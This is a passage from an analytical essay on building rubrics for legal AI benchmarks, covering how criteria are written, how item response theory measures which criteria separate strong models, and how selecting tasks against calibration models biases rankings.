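The August expansion is the most automated. *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes a fictional law firm with 266 matters and 9,288 files. Each matter begins as a short specification, with facts such as a 10% escrow (money held back after a sale) or a two-year non-compete clause. Software turns the specification into 10 to 200 documents and records which document contains which fact. If the task is to find all the matters with a certain combination of terms, the correct list comes straight from the specifications, and the rubric breaks it into criteria. Such criteria require little judgement from lawyers, because a matter either has the terms or does not. The same method would not be enough for a rubric on whether the advice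 to Crestview's buyer is wise.

The May release, which includes the Crestview memo, is harder to assess. Grupen and colleagues call its criteria expert-written, but they also thank a colleague for a "document and scenario generation pipeline" that helped them produce tasks at scale. Software therefore helped create at least the scenarios and documents. micro1, a competitor, calls both the tasks and the materials synthetic, and Harvey's own acknowledgement partly supports this. Harvey does not say in its announcement whether software also drafted criteria that lawyers then checked.

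PLawBench's experts spent an average of three hours on each task, or about 12 minutes per criterion, including the time for the question and the reference answer. At that pace, Harvey's 75,000 criteria would take around 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work for one lawyer. A company of Harvey's size could pay for that, so the amount of work doesn't show that software wrote any of the criteria.

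A criterion that a language model drafts and a lawyer carefully checks may be as good as one the lawyer writes alone. The greater risk is that the model omits criteria. It may miss the same points that similar models miss in their memos, and a lawyer who only corrects the draft may not notice. The rubric would then be weakest on the points that strong models commonly miss.

### When good lawyers disagree

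A criterion must be objective in the sense that graders agree on whether a memo says something, even if they disagree on whether it deserves credit for saying it. In one examination question in *LexRubric*, a courier leaves a parcel at the wrong door, and Qian opens it, believing it is his. He later refuses to return the flying disc inside. Some people argue that Qian has committed fraud, and the question asks whether the candidate agrees. The rubric gives 7 points for disagreeing and 8 for explaining that Qian did not intend to take someone else's property when he got the parcel. It deducts 5 points for treating his refusal as fraud. Any grader can apply these criteria, and they are fair if the law is as clear as the reference answer suggests. If respected lawyers were divided, however, the criteria would penalize a defensible view.

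Some disagreements disappear when the question includes more facts. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to indicate which country's or state's law applies, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. Where the law is unsettled, the rubric writer can ask the model to recognize that. Under the standards behind *LexRubric*, the model should ask for a missing fact if it causes the uncertainty. If nothing the client could add would resolve the uncertainty, the model should say so, and if the law is clear, it should give a definite answer.

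Suppose one of Crestview's licences forbids assignment without consent but does not mention a change of control, and courts disagree on whether a merger counts as an assignment. A criterion requiring the memo to say "consent is needed" would fail a competent lawyer who takes the other view, while one requiring it to "discuss the assignment clause" would pass almost anyone. Two narrower criteria work better. The first requires the memo to state that courts disagree. The second requires it either to recommend asking for consent or to explain why the buyer can accept the risk of closing without it. A negative criterion could apply if the memo presents either view as settled law. The rubric should also penalize needless doubt about settled points, or it will favour a model that hedges everything.

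Severity ratings are a less obvious source of disagreement. The Crestview rubric checks the severity rating the memo gives an issue, and two experienced partners could easily differ on whether a risk is high or medium. Under the all-pass rule, one such difference is enough to fail an otherwise perfect memo. The journalist Bob Ambrogi makes the related point on LawNext, a legal technology news site, that the benchmark's standard for good legal work reflects choices by the team at Harvey, which sells legal AI. The designers could reduce disagreement over severity by defining each level in the instruction, or by accepting either rating if the memo gives a sound reason for it.

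Another approach is to reward the reasoning more than the result. micro1 argues that lawyers may disagree about what a strong document looks like but agree much more about the reasoning behind it. In a PLawBench example about a couple who won the lottery after a sham divorce, the analysis is worth 30 of 80 points and the conclusion only 10, so an answer that reaches a different conclusion could still score fairly well. But the analysis points reward the steps the rubric's author had in mind, and Shi and colleagues give credit for reasoning only if the answer follows the correct logical sequence. A lawyer who argued the case along different lines would lose many of those points as well.

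### When a sound answer is not on the list

A rubric's author may not think of every good way to handle a matter, even where lawyers agree on the law. The New Hampshire rubric severely penalizes answers that mention pretrial motions or defences such as suppression of evidence, the right to a speedy trial or time limits for prosecution. The author was probably trying to discourage a generic list of defences. But the question leaves out how the police got the video from the man's phone. If they searched the phone unlawfully, asking the court to exclude the video could be an excellent strategy, because the video is the main evidence against him. An answer that raised this possibility would lose at least 8 points. A safer criterion would penalize listing such defences without connecting them to the facts.

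Positive criteria can also be too narrow. The same rubric gives 10 points for citing *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a federal appeals decision on the right to record the police. The author could instead ask for authority that protects this right, "such as" *Glik*. This wording fits the instructions for the LLM judge in *LexRubric*, which say to treat items after "such as" as examples and not to require all of them. However, the grader must then know whether some other case really protects the right. That conflicts with the rule that a criterion should be self-contained, and an LLM judge might accept a case that is irrelevant or doesn't exist. A narrow criterion, though, relies on the author to foresee which authorities good answers might cite. The broad version seems better for points that good lawyers could support in several ways, if the grader can check the sources. Where only one statute or clause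 governs, there is little reason to leave the criterion open.

Planting issues only partly solves the problem. A generated contract may also contain an issue that nobody intended, such as two conflicting notice periods. A partner would prefer a memo that points out the conflict, but the rubric gives no credit for it.

Authors can correct a rubric after seeing a good answer they didn't expect, but changing tasks makes old and new scores harder to compare. The authors updated 17 of LegalReasonBench's 50 matters between the other seven models' runs and Gemini 4 Argon's. To compare Gemini 4 Argon fairly with six of those models, micro1 could use only the 33 matters on which it and the other model had answered the same version.

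## What makes a criterion separate two strong models

A criterion can be correct and well drafted without separating two models. If both memos about Crestview say that the hosting contract requires consent, both get the same mark. Making a criterion harder doesn't necessarily fix this, though rubric authors often try it. The simplest measure of a criterion's difficulty is the share of models that fail it. For the criterion to separate models by quality, better models must also meet it more often than worse ones.

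A criterion that no model meets is as difficult as possible but doesn't discriminate between models. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its 120 private tasks. Under the all-pass rule, each one had made its task impossible to pass. If they were in 17 different tasks, 14% of the tasks were impossible for any model to pass.

Criteria and tasks that every model passes or every model fails are common. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026), a test of AI agents on office and computing work, ranks 13 models on 105 public tasks. All the models passed 19 of the tasks and all failed another 27, so 44% of the tasks could not help rank them on a pass-or-fail basis. The tasks that some models passed and others failed separated the models best.

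### Measuring discrimination

The simplest measure of how well a criterion separates models is the item-total correlation. Each model gets a 1 if its answer meets the criterion and a 0 if not, and these marks are correlated with the models' total scores. A value near 1 means that high-scoring models meet the criterion and low-scoring ones don't. A value near 0 means that meeting the criterion has little to do with the total, and a negative value means that weaker models are more likely to meet it. The total should exclude the criterion being tested, so that it isn't correlated with itself.

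Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, treats difficulty and discrimination as separate numbers. In its two-parameter model, the probability that a model meets a criterion is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

where t is the model's ability, b is the criterion's difficulty on the same scale, and a is its discrimination. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The larger a is, the more steeply P rises around that point.

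Suppose two strong models have abilities of 2.0 and 2.5. Four invented criteria would separate them to very different degrees:

| Criterion | a | b | Weaker model meets it | Stronger model meets it | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | 0 | 95.3% | 97.7% | 2.4 |
| Matched to the models | 1.5 | 2.25 | 40.7% | 59.3% | 18.5 |
| Matched, with higher discrimination | 3 | 2.25 | 32.1% | 67.9% | 35.8 |
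| Very hard | 1.5 | 5 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 1.2 |

The easy criterion could still separate weak models from each other very well. It has the same discrimination parameter, a, as the matched criterion, but its difficulty is far below the ability of the two strong models.

The formula for information combines both properties:

I = a²P(1 − P)

Information measures how much one verdict helps to estimate a model's ability. P(1 − P) is 0.25 for a criterion the model meets half the time and 0.0475 for one it meets 95% of the time. If both have the same a, the second carries 19% as much information, so an author would need about five like it to match one of the first. With criteria the model meets 99% of the time, the author would need about 25.

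*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to choose criteria for rubrics in finance, healthcare, law and general tasks. On one group of financial tasks, it reached its target correlation with 49 criteria instead of 131. It also warns that results from a few models can't establish a separate value of *a* for each criterion. A rubric author who has tested only four or five models should use pass rates and item-total correlations as a rough check rather than try to fit these curves.

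Asking an LLM to predict which criteria will separate two strong models seems unreliable. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested 42 models on reading comprehension questions, and their direct estimates did not reliably predict which questions separated stronger students from weaker ones. Predicting which criteria separate AI models may be easier, but a rubric author can find out by running the models.

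### Four models and six criteria

In the invented example below, four models met 96%, 94%, 92% and 90% of the other criteria in a benchmark. The last two columns show how many models meet each new criterion for the Crestview memo and how its marks correlate with the models' earlier scores.

| Criterion: the memo... | A (96%) | B (94%) | C (92%) | D (90%) | Models that meet it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
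| states that the hosting contract requires consent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 | undefined |
| gives the fee set out in a side letter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 4 | undefined |
| reconciles two definitions of a change of control | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 0.89 |
| points out that an amendment is missing from the files | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 0.77 |
| rates the loan repayment as a high risk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
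| states that a merger counts as an assignment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 | −0.89 |

Three of these criteria are equally difficult, since two of the four models meet each one, but their correlations range from −0.89 to 0.89. Simply counting the criteria each model meets is also misleading, because Model D, the weakest, meets three of the six, while B and C meet two each.

The author should keep the consent criterion if a client needs to know the point, but shouldn't expect it to separate these models. For the side letter criterion, the author should try to find the fee using only the files the models had. If the letter isn't in those files, the criterion is broken and the author has to remove it. If a lawyer can find the fee, the criterion is worth keeping because a later model may meet it.

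The criteria on the two definitions and the missing amendment are the useful ones. The definitions criterion separates models A and B from C and D, but only the amendment criterion separates A from B. A rubric with only criteria like the one on definitions would leave A and B, the two best models, tied.

The marks for the risk rating are unrelated to the earlier scores, perhaps because the instruction doesn't define "high". The judge may also be marking inconsistently, which the author can check by having it grade the same memos again.

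The merger criterion ranks the models backwards, probably because the law is unsettled. The memos from A and B describe the disagreement among courts, while those from C and D present one view as fact and get the mark. A lawyer reading the memos would probably notice this. According to Nagl, one advantage of expert graders is that they can recognize a defensible answer that the answer key doesn't cover. The author should rewrite the criterion so that A and B get the mark.

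Criteria can also favor weaker answers, which meet them by avoiding the work. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that generates and repairs rubrics, looks for negative criteria that an answer can satisfy by saying nothing. Its example is "Does not fabricate data", which it would replace with a requirement to use the specific values in the prompt. In a legal rubric, "does not misstate the termination fee" has the same weakness, and "gives the termination fee as $3.5 million" is better.

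A negative correlation doesn't prove that a criterion is faulty, because the model that is weaker overall may be better at that kind of work. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that in a May 2026 comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1% of all tasks and GPT-5.5 passed 2.1%, yet GPT-5.5 led in regulated and emerging-company work. With so few passes, that lead may rest on one or two tasks, but the chance that it reflects a real strength is a good reason to read the answers before deleting a criterion.

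Four models are also too few for the correlations to be reliable. If two of the four met a criterion by chance, they would be the best two one time in six, so a long rubric would contain several criteria that looked useful by luck. If six of twelve models met a criterion by chance, they would be the best six one time in 924.

The models also need to be close in strength to those the benchmark will compare. *LexRubric* used three Qwen3 models, with 4 billion, 14 billion and 235 billion parameters, to find tasks that discriminated poorly. A task that separates the smallest of these models from the largest may not separate two of today's leading models.

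### Which legal content still separates strong models

Most criteria in current legal benchmarks provide little information about the leading models. On Vals AI's leaderboard of November 19, 2026, the five models with the highest criterion pass rates averaged about 96%. At equal discrimination, a criterion that these models meet 96% of the time provides 15% as much information as one they meet half the time. A rubric with 60 criteria would then provide at most about as much information as nine criteria that the models meet half the time.

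Overlap between criteria reduces that further. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) edited answers to meet or fail one criterion at a time and checked whether the verdicts on other criteria also changed. Other verdicts changed for 53% of the expert-written criteria that answers had originally met, but only 29% of those they had failed. Rubrics are therefore more likely to double-count the points that models already get right.

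Sorting the criteria by area of law reveals little about the top five models on Vals AI's board. In energy law, their pass rates are within 0.5 percentage points of each other. The widest gaps, in intellectual property and corporate governance, are 3.2 points. Sorting the criteria by the kind of work they require reveals more.

Spotting the main issues in a case seems to have become too easy to separate strong models. In *ChJGBench* (2026), which tests models on writing Chinese court judgments, models generally identified the disputed issues, with little variation between them. Choosing the correct criminal charge separated models better, although their average scores on it were also fairly high. Their clearest weakness was citing the right legal basis, especially in civil and administrative cases. A low average leaves room for better models to score higher on that criterion, but doesn't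 guarantee that they will.

PRBench divides its legal criteria into eight categories. Three cover whether the answer states the law accurately, applies it to the facts and follows the correct procedure. The other five are handling uncertainty, practical utility, risk and ethical disclosure, supplemental insight and following instructions. Akyürek and colleagues compared six leading models of 2025 on these categories. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 Fast Reasoning by more than 10% on procedural correctness and also led on legal accuracy, uncertainty and practical utility, but Grok 4 Fast Reasoning led by a large margin on risk and ethical disclosure. Their overall scores on the harder half of the legal questions, 0.38 and 0.33, don't show that each model was stronger in different categories.

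Gemini 2.5 Pro followed instructions remarkably well even though it wasn't among the top four models overall, so instruction-following criteria would be a poor guide to which model knows more law. The largest gap that Akyürek and colleagues mention is on a cluster of criteria about a specialist subject, corporate and international tax law, where GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. They picked this cluster from many, so the gap probably overstates how far apart the models are on a typical specialist subject.

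Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, give the best breakdown of why models fail criteria on long assignments with many files. They ran models on 1,251 tasks from Harvey's benchmark and used a script to sort the failed criteria by cause, based on the judge's explanations. They then repeated the runs with Parthenon, their addition to the harness, which supplies checklists, legal reference data and tools for checking figures, dates and sources. The table gives the percentage of all criteria that failed for each main cause.

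| Cause of failure | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 with Parthenon | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Parthenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing facts or entities | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Numbers or dates | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Use of legal rules | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Form of the document | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coverage | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| All causes, including others | 20.2 | 17.2 | 10.1 | 9.8 |

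Without Parthenon, Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate on the criteria was three percentage points lower than GPT-5.5's. Missing facts and wrong or missing numbers account for nearly half of that difference, and the use of legal rules accounts for another sixth. The form of the document accounts for very little of it. This supports writing criteria about exact amounts, deadlines and facts buried in the files, such as the total exposure in the Crestview memo.

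With Parthenon, however, the difference shrinks to 0.3 points. Careful checking, which software around a model can enforce, apparently accounted for much of the original gap. Some of that gap may also have come from the harnesses, since one model first ran in Codex and the other in Claude Code. A firm that already has good checking software should test models inside it, because criteria that separate the models elsewhere may not do so there.

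Geng and Liu's script classifies almost no failures as failures to combine information from several documents, probably because a memo that fails to reconcile two contracts may be counted as missing a fact or containing a wrong number. In *Claw-Eval-Live*, the tasks that best separated models included a monthly sales reconciliation and a merger of several documents. Those are office tasks, but reconciling contracts makes similar demands.

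The evidence on uncertainty is harder to interpret. GPT-5 leads PRBench's uncertainty category, which includes asking about missing facts. This suggests that noticing what a client or file has left out could separate models. In *LexRubric*, even the four highest-scoring models ranged from 41% to 70% on ethics and safety, the dimension that covers overconfident advice. But one criterion in that dimension requires the answer to say that the priority of some debts should be verified against complete records. A model could meet many such criteria by adding a standard disclaimer, which a supervising lawyer might not value much.

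Criteria for what a memo should leave out may separate current models more sharply than criteria for what it should contain. Among the top 15 results on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, criterion pass rates range from 89.3% to 96.0%, while material hallucinations range from 0.03 to 1.68 per task. Muse Spark 1.3 has both the highest pass rate and the most hallucinations. There is less evidence about criteria that penalize correctly stated but irrelevant law. PRBench includes such criteria but has no separate category for them, so its results don't show whether strong models differ on them.

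### Does selecting for discrimination distort the benchmark?

A lawyer could object that a rubric should describe good work, regardless of what current models get right. A client needs to know that a sale requires consent, and this is just as important when every model mentions it. Chen and colleagues' method would assign zero information to the consent criterion in the four-model table and exclude it. The method gives more weight to the remaining criteria that have more information, so a criterion's influence depends on how well it separates models, not on how much a mistake would harm the client.

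Removing easy criteria also makes differences look larger without adding any evidence. Suppose one model meets 57 of 60 criteria and another meets 54, so they score 95% and 90%. If the author deletes 50 criteria that both models meet, the scores become 70% and 40%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 30, but the models still differ by three criteria. A reader might conclude that the second model's memo is mostly wrong, when it meets 90% of the lawyers' original criteria.

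Item-total correlations are a more serious problem for skills that few criteria test. The correlations are higher for criteria that agree with the overall ranking, which depends mostly on the skills that many criteria test. Among the top four models in *LexRubric*, the overall score and the ethics and safety score have a correlation of only about 0.2, so selecting by correlation would tend to remove ethics criteria even if they were sound. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) limits its method to rubrics whose criteria all indicate one shared target, and legal work may not meet that condition. Desai and colleagues likewise treat a poor fit as a reason to examine a benchmark more closely, because a poor fit alone doesn't show that the benchmark is invalid.

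The objection is therefore right that a criterion's ability to separate models shouldn't decide whether it belongs in a rubric. Lawyers should first select criteria by relevance. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which five expert personas list the objectives of a task and rate every criterion against each objective from 0 to 3. Practising lawyers could use the same scale. They should remove any criterion that serves none of the objectives, even if it separates models perfectly.

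Evaluators can then use discrimination to choose the criteria for comparing strong models, and keep the basic duties in a separate list of minimum requirements with its own result. Keeping them adds little except grading time, and under the all-pass rule a criterion that every model meets doesn't change any model's result. If a cheaper or newer model fails to mention that the sale needs consent, the minimum list will reveal the omission, whereas a rubric trimmed to the most informative criteria would not.

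## Setting difficulty against the models the authors can see

Authors can rarely tell from a draft task whether strong models will pass it. Most find out by running it on the models available at the time, and many then keep only the tasks that those models fail.

For BigLaw Bench: Research, presented in March 2026, Harvey worked with Snorkel AI, a company that produces expert-written data, to find problems in US case law that leading models could not solve even with web search. In one problem, a company bought a business and owed the seller further payments if the business did well. The model has to assess whether the buyer broke the contract by reallocating overhead and reassigning key salespeople. Harvey counted an answer as a failure if it met fewer than 60% of the criteria, because it found that answers below that level stopped being useful. A slightly wrong analysis that cited the principal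 cases could still give a lawyer a head start. Harvey also warned against esoteric tasks, because they easily make models fail but solving them wouldn't help anyone in practice.

Akyürek and colleagues chose PRBench's hard legal questions after testing the models. They ranked all 500 legal questions by the average score of the 20 models they were comparing and put the lower half into a Hard subset. They took this method from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that also has a hard subset. In late 2025 the best model scored 0.50 on all the legal questions and 0.37 on the Hard subset. Part of this drop is automatic, since the lowest-scoring half of any set has a lower average than the whole. With web search, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.40 on the Hard subset.

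Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, applied a stricter rule to academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), they tested every question on leading models and rejected it if a model answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025. Low scores were to be expected from models of that generation, because the rule had removed the questions they could answer.

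*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The authors kept a question if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question, with different names or a different layout, and kept those that at least one of seven models failed. The exam includes no legal work, but 16 of the 18 models in its main ranking came out after the authors finished collecting questions, so it is a good test of whether questions that earlier models got wrong are still hard for later ones.

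### One failure may be bad luck

A model's answers vary from run to run, so it may pass a task that it failed before. Suppose an author has 1,000 draft tasks, half easy and half hard, and the calibration model passes the easy ones 90% of the time and the hard ones 30% of the time. In one run, the model fails about 400 tasks, 350 hard and 50 easy. If the same model tries those 400 again, it will pass about 105 of the hard tasks and 45 of the easy ones. Its score on them will rise from 0% to 37.5%, even though the model hasn't changed.

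The remedy is to run the model several times, but it matters how the author uses the runs:

| The author keeps a task if the model... | Tasks kept | Easy tasks among them | Score on a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails it on one run | 400 | 50 | 37.5% |
| fails it on both of two runs | 250 | 5 | 31.2% |
| fails it on all of four runs | 120 | practically 0 | 30.0% |
| passes it on at most four of eight runs | 474 | 2 or 3 | 30.3% |

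Requiring the model to fail every run removes the easy tasks, but it also discards three quarters of the hard ones, because a model with a 30% chance of passing usually passes at least once in four tries. The last rule keeps 471 of the 500 hard tasks. Real tasks don't fall into two neat groups, so requiring repeated failure would also favour the hardest ones, and some of those will be impossible for any model to pass because the rubric is wrong.

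Even with eight runs per problem, selection still depends partly on luck. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of whether models really improve when they train on their own output, selected problems that a model solved in roughly 25% to 75% of eight tries. The average solve rate in those tries was 52.2%. When the study measured the same problems again with 128 tries, the average was 55.2%, and more of the problems fell outside the intended range. It used the second measurement as the baseline for judging improvement. Benchmark authors can do the same by discarding the scores from the selection runs and publishing only new ones.

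Scores on legal tasks vary enough between runs for this to matter. micro1 ran every model three times on each matter in LegalReasonBench, and taking the best of the three runs instead of their average raises the models' overall scores by 5 to 7 percentage points. A task on which a model usually meets 62% of the criteria could easily fall below Harvey's 60% line on a single run. Repeating the runs is also affordable. One run of one matter with Claude Fable 5.1 cost micro1 about $25, including the judges, so eight runs of all 50 matters would cost about $10,000. That is a lot for an academic group but small compared with the cost of having lawyers write the rubrics.

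Luck probably had little effect on which questions entered PRBench's Hard subset, because each question's score is averaged over 20 models. But the average is also low when the weaker models fail a question and the strongest models pass it, so some Hard questions may be easy for the strongest models.

### Hard for one model, easy for its rival

Repeated runs don't help with tasks that a model always fails. Suppose two models each score 80% on the full pool because each always fails the same 20% of tasks on every run, and the two models' failures are independent. If the author keeps only the tasks that the first model fails, the first scores 0% and the second scores 80%. A law firm would conclude that the second model is far better, when the gap exists only because the author used the first model for calibration.

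*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) shows why a panel of calibration models has the same bias. Suppose the benchmark's author tests each task on four models and keeps it if fewer than two pass. When exactly one of the other three passes, the result of the fourth model, A, decides whether the task is kept, and it is kept only if A fails. A's score on the remaining tasks can therefore be no higher than it would be if an outside model had taken A's place on the panel. This holds as long as A is scored on the same answers that were used to select the tasks.

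New answers don't necessarily remove the penalty. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Li found that it persisted when the panel's models answered the questions in a different prompt format, which suggests that it reflects lasting weaknesses in those models as well as luck. When half the panel came from one line of models, other models in that line were also at a small disadvantage, even though they had not voted. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reported something similar for older language models. Their ranking depended on which model had filtered the questions, and the filtered questions could be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filter. So a legal benchmark that uses one Claude model for calibration may put other Claude models at a disadvantage too.

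Using models from several developers makes the comparison between those models fairer, but it can still make an equally able model outside that group look much stronger. If the author keeps every task that at least one of the two models in the example fails, 36% of the pool remains and both models score 44%. A third model of equal ability, whose failures are independent of theirs, would score 80% on the same tasks. If the author keeps only the tasks that both models fail, 4% of the pool remains, the first two models score 0%, and the third still scores 80%.

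The real gap should be much smaller, because models share many weak spots. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial question. Nobody knows how much the leading models' weak spots overlap in legal work, but an author can check for bias by keeping one or two models out of the selection. The author runs all the models on the full pool and again on the selected tasks. In the example, the bias is obvious because the calibration model falls from 80% to 0% while the reserved model stays at 80%. With real models, the author would compare a calibration model and a reserved model that scored about the same on the full pool, and see whether the calibration model falls further on the selected tasks.

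Testing a reserved model reveals the bias but doesn't remove it. The simplest correction is to leave the calibration models out of the ranking on the hard tasks and report their scores only on the full pool. PRBench would then have no models left in its Hard ranking, because all 20 ranked models were used to select the Hard questions. Each model counted for only a twentieth of the selection, so the direct effect on any one of them is probably small, but a developer with several models among the 20 had more influence on which questions counted as hard.

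A hard subset also doesn't necessarily make close comparisons more reliable. Li cites an analysis of the 30 best results on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, in which no model was reliably better than the next one down. The analysts then rescored the models on only the tasks that some, but not all, of the top 20 had solved. The scores spread out and the models in three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but there was still no reliable difference between any neighbours.

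### Criteria written after reading the answers

Calibration affects the rubrics as well as the choice of tasks, because rubric authors who run drafts on a model usually read what it writes. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software developers write criteria for a model's output while grading samples of it. The model had to pick out names from tweets. Five developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing the output they wanted to require this only of most items. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also work out those criteria as they grade. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting change criteria drift.

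Both kinds of drift could distort a legal rubric. Suppose the calibration model's memo on Crestview doesn't mention that an amendment is missing, and the author adds a criterion about it. A rival model tends to cite clauses that don't exist, but the author hasn't read its memo and adds no criterion for that. The rubric now penalizes the first model's typical fault but not the rival's, even if both are equally serious. The change to "most items" could lower the standard to what current models can do. An author who sees several memos fail to reconcile two definitions of a change of control may decide that mentioning both is enough, and the next generation of models will meet that standard easily.

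This influence could have affected some of PRBench's rubrics. About 30% of its tasks are multi-turn conversations in which GPT OSS 20B, Mistral Medium or DeepSeek R1 wrote the earlier replies. The experts wrote their rubrics after those conversations, so they had already seen how one of these models handled the matter. Mistral Medium is also one of the models that Akyürek and colleagues ranked. It is unknown whether this changed any scores, but the tasks are public, so anyone could check whether the three models, and others from the same families, do worse on the conversations than on the single questions.

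The natural remedy is to write the criteria before seeing any answers. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2024) compared criteria written before and after seeing answers. Ten experts (five dietitians and five mathematics teachers), ten lay people and five LLMs wrote criteria after reading only the assignment, then revised them after reading answers from three models. The experts contributed much of their specialist knowledge before seeing the answers. One dietitian, for example, wanted the model to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. After seeing the answers, all three groups wrote criteria about things that appeared in them, and the experts were often reacting to errors.

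This suggests that lawyers lose little by drafting first, and gain some independence from the models. They still have reason to look at answers afterwards. Shankar and colleagues argue that nobody can settle all the criteria in advance, and an untested rubric may penalize a sound argument that its author didn't foresee. Both studies are small and neither involved lawyers. A partner who has corrected junior lawyers' memos for twenty years has seen most of the ways a memo can go wrong, and may revise less than a developer facing an unfamiliar task. But Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers, who are also experienced, often change their marking schemes as they grade.

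A reasonable compromise is for the author to draft the rubric first and then read unlabelled answers from several models and at least one lawyer. The author marks every criterion added or loosened after reading them, and calculates the scores with and without those changes. If two models swap places in the ranking, a second lawyer who hasn't seen the answers can decide which changes a client would care about. This adds almost no work beyond keeping the first draft.

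### Models that the authors cannot test yet

Laboratories test new models internally before releasing them. When an author sets a benchmark's difficulty using the best public model, a stronger one often already exists, and by the time the benchmark comes out, other laboratories may have models just as strong.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how quickly a set of past failures can become easy. Kelly and colleagues finished writing variants on July 26, 2026, and in their November results the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. That gives a score of 0.89 on the saturation index from Akhtar and colleagues, close to the very high range. Part of the change is surely progress in the models, but the entry rule was also lenient. A question could qualify on one error in as many as 20 attempts, even if the error came from the smallest model on the panel.

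The exam still separates strong models when they have to be consistent. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer a question and its three variants four times each and get all 16 answers right. GPT-6.2 Astra managed this for 92.4% of the groups and Gemini 4 Carbon for 80.5%. This 12-point gap is clearly larger than the margin of error, whereas the 2.2-point gap on single tries is about as large as the margin. The stricter measure magnifies small differences by design, but a firm that uses a model for the same task every day would care about this difference.

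For each of the 12 best models, most groups with any errors had them on only one of the four variants, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. A lawyer who finds a task that a model fails should therefore write a few variants, for instance by changing the names, the amounts and the order of the documents. If the model fails only the original, the failure may have more to do with the wording than with legal skill.

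Models initially scored much lower on *Humanity's Last Exam*, which used a stricter rule. But Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3, which Gemini 4 has since replaced, reached 48.4%.

A benchmark calibrated against a weak model can be too easy for stronger models from the start. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find errors in medical reasoning, built a hard subset of 700 cases partly from questions that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had failed eight times out of eight. Nine stronger models scored on average only 1.5 points lower on the subset than on the full test. Answering a medical question is a different task from finding an error in someone else's answer, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the small model's failures seem to have been a poor guide to what the stronger ones would find hard.

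Ovcharov (2026) gives a clearer example from law in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, which uses 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four possible answers, without the question, in eight random orders. If it picked the right answer at least five times, he removed the item, because a model could apparently pass it without reading the question. On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku got 20.4% right without the question, less than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, got 51.5%, also without the question. Most of the other models tested did little better than chance, so a check with a few of those would have missed the problem. Reserved models are useful here only if at least one is stronger than the calibration model.

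That is an argument for early access to unreleased models. Some developers already allow it, and micro1 scored Gemini 4 Hydrogen in an early-access mode. But if authors choose tasks because one laboratory's new model fails them, they put that laboratory at a disadvantage for cooperating. The laboratory could also see the tasks as they pass through its systems. It seems better to use an unreleased model only to check difficulty. If it scores near the ceiling, the authors know before publication that they need harder tasks, which they can write without looking at its mistakes.

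Authors can also define difficulty without using a model. Legora (2026), a company that sells AI software to lawyers, sorts the cases in its benchmark by how long they would take a senior associate. Short cases take up to half a day, such as marking up a confidentiality agreement. Medium ones take one to three days, and long ones take a week or more, such as drafting a multinational's transfer pricing file from its accounts. Legora reports that nine models from three developers scored about the same on short cases but further apart on long ones. It publishes only relative scores, without margins of error, and it has a commercial interest in the result. But the measure doesn't favour any model, and lawyers understand it because they bill by the hour.

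However, the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models tended to do better on the kinds of question that people got wrong more often, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models struggled to count objects in pictures, which people found easy. Legal work may show a similar pattern. Reading 300 leases takes an associate weeks but may be routine for a model, while a one-page letter that depends on knowing when to keep quiet could be harder for it. Time is therefore more useful for ensuring that a benchmark includes substantial work than for predicting scores.

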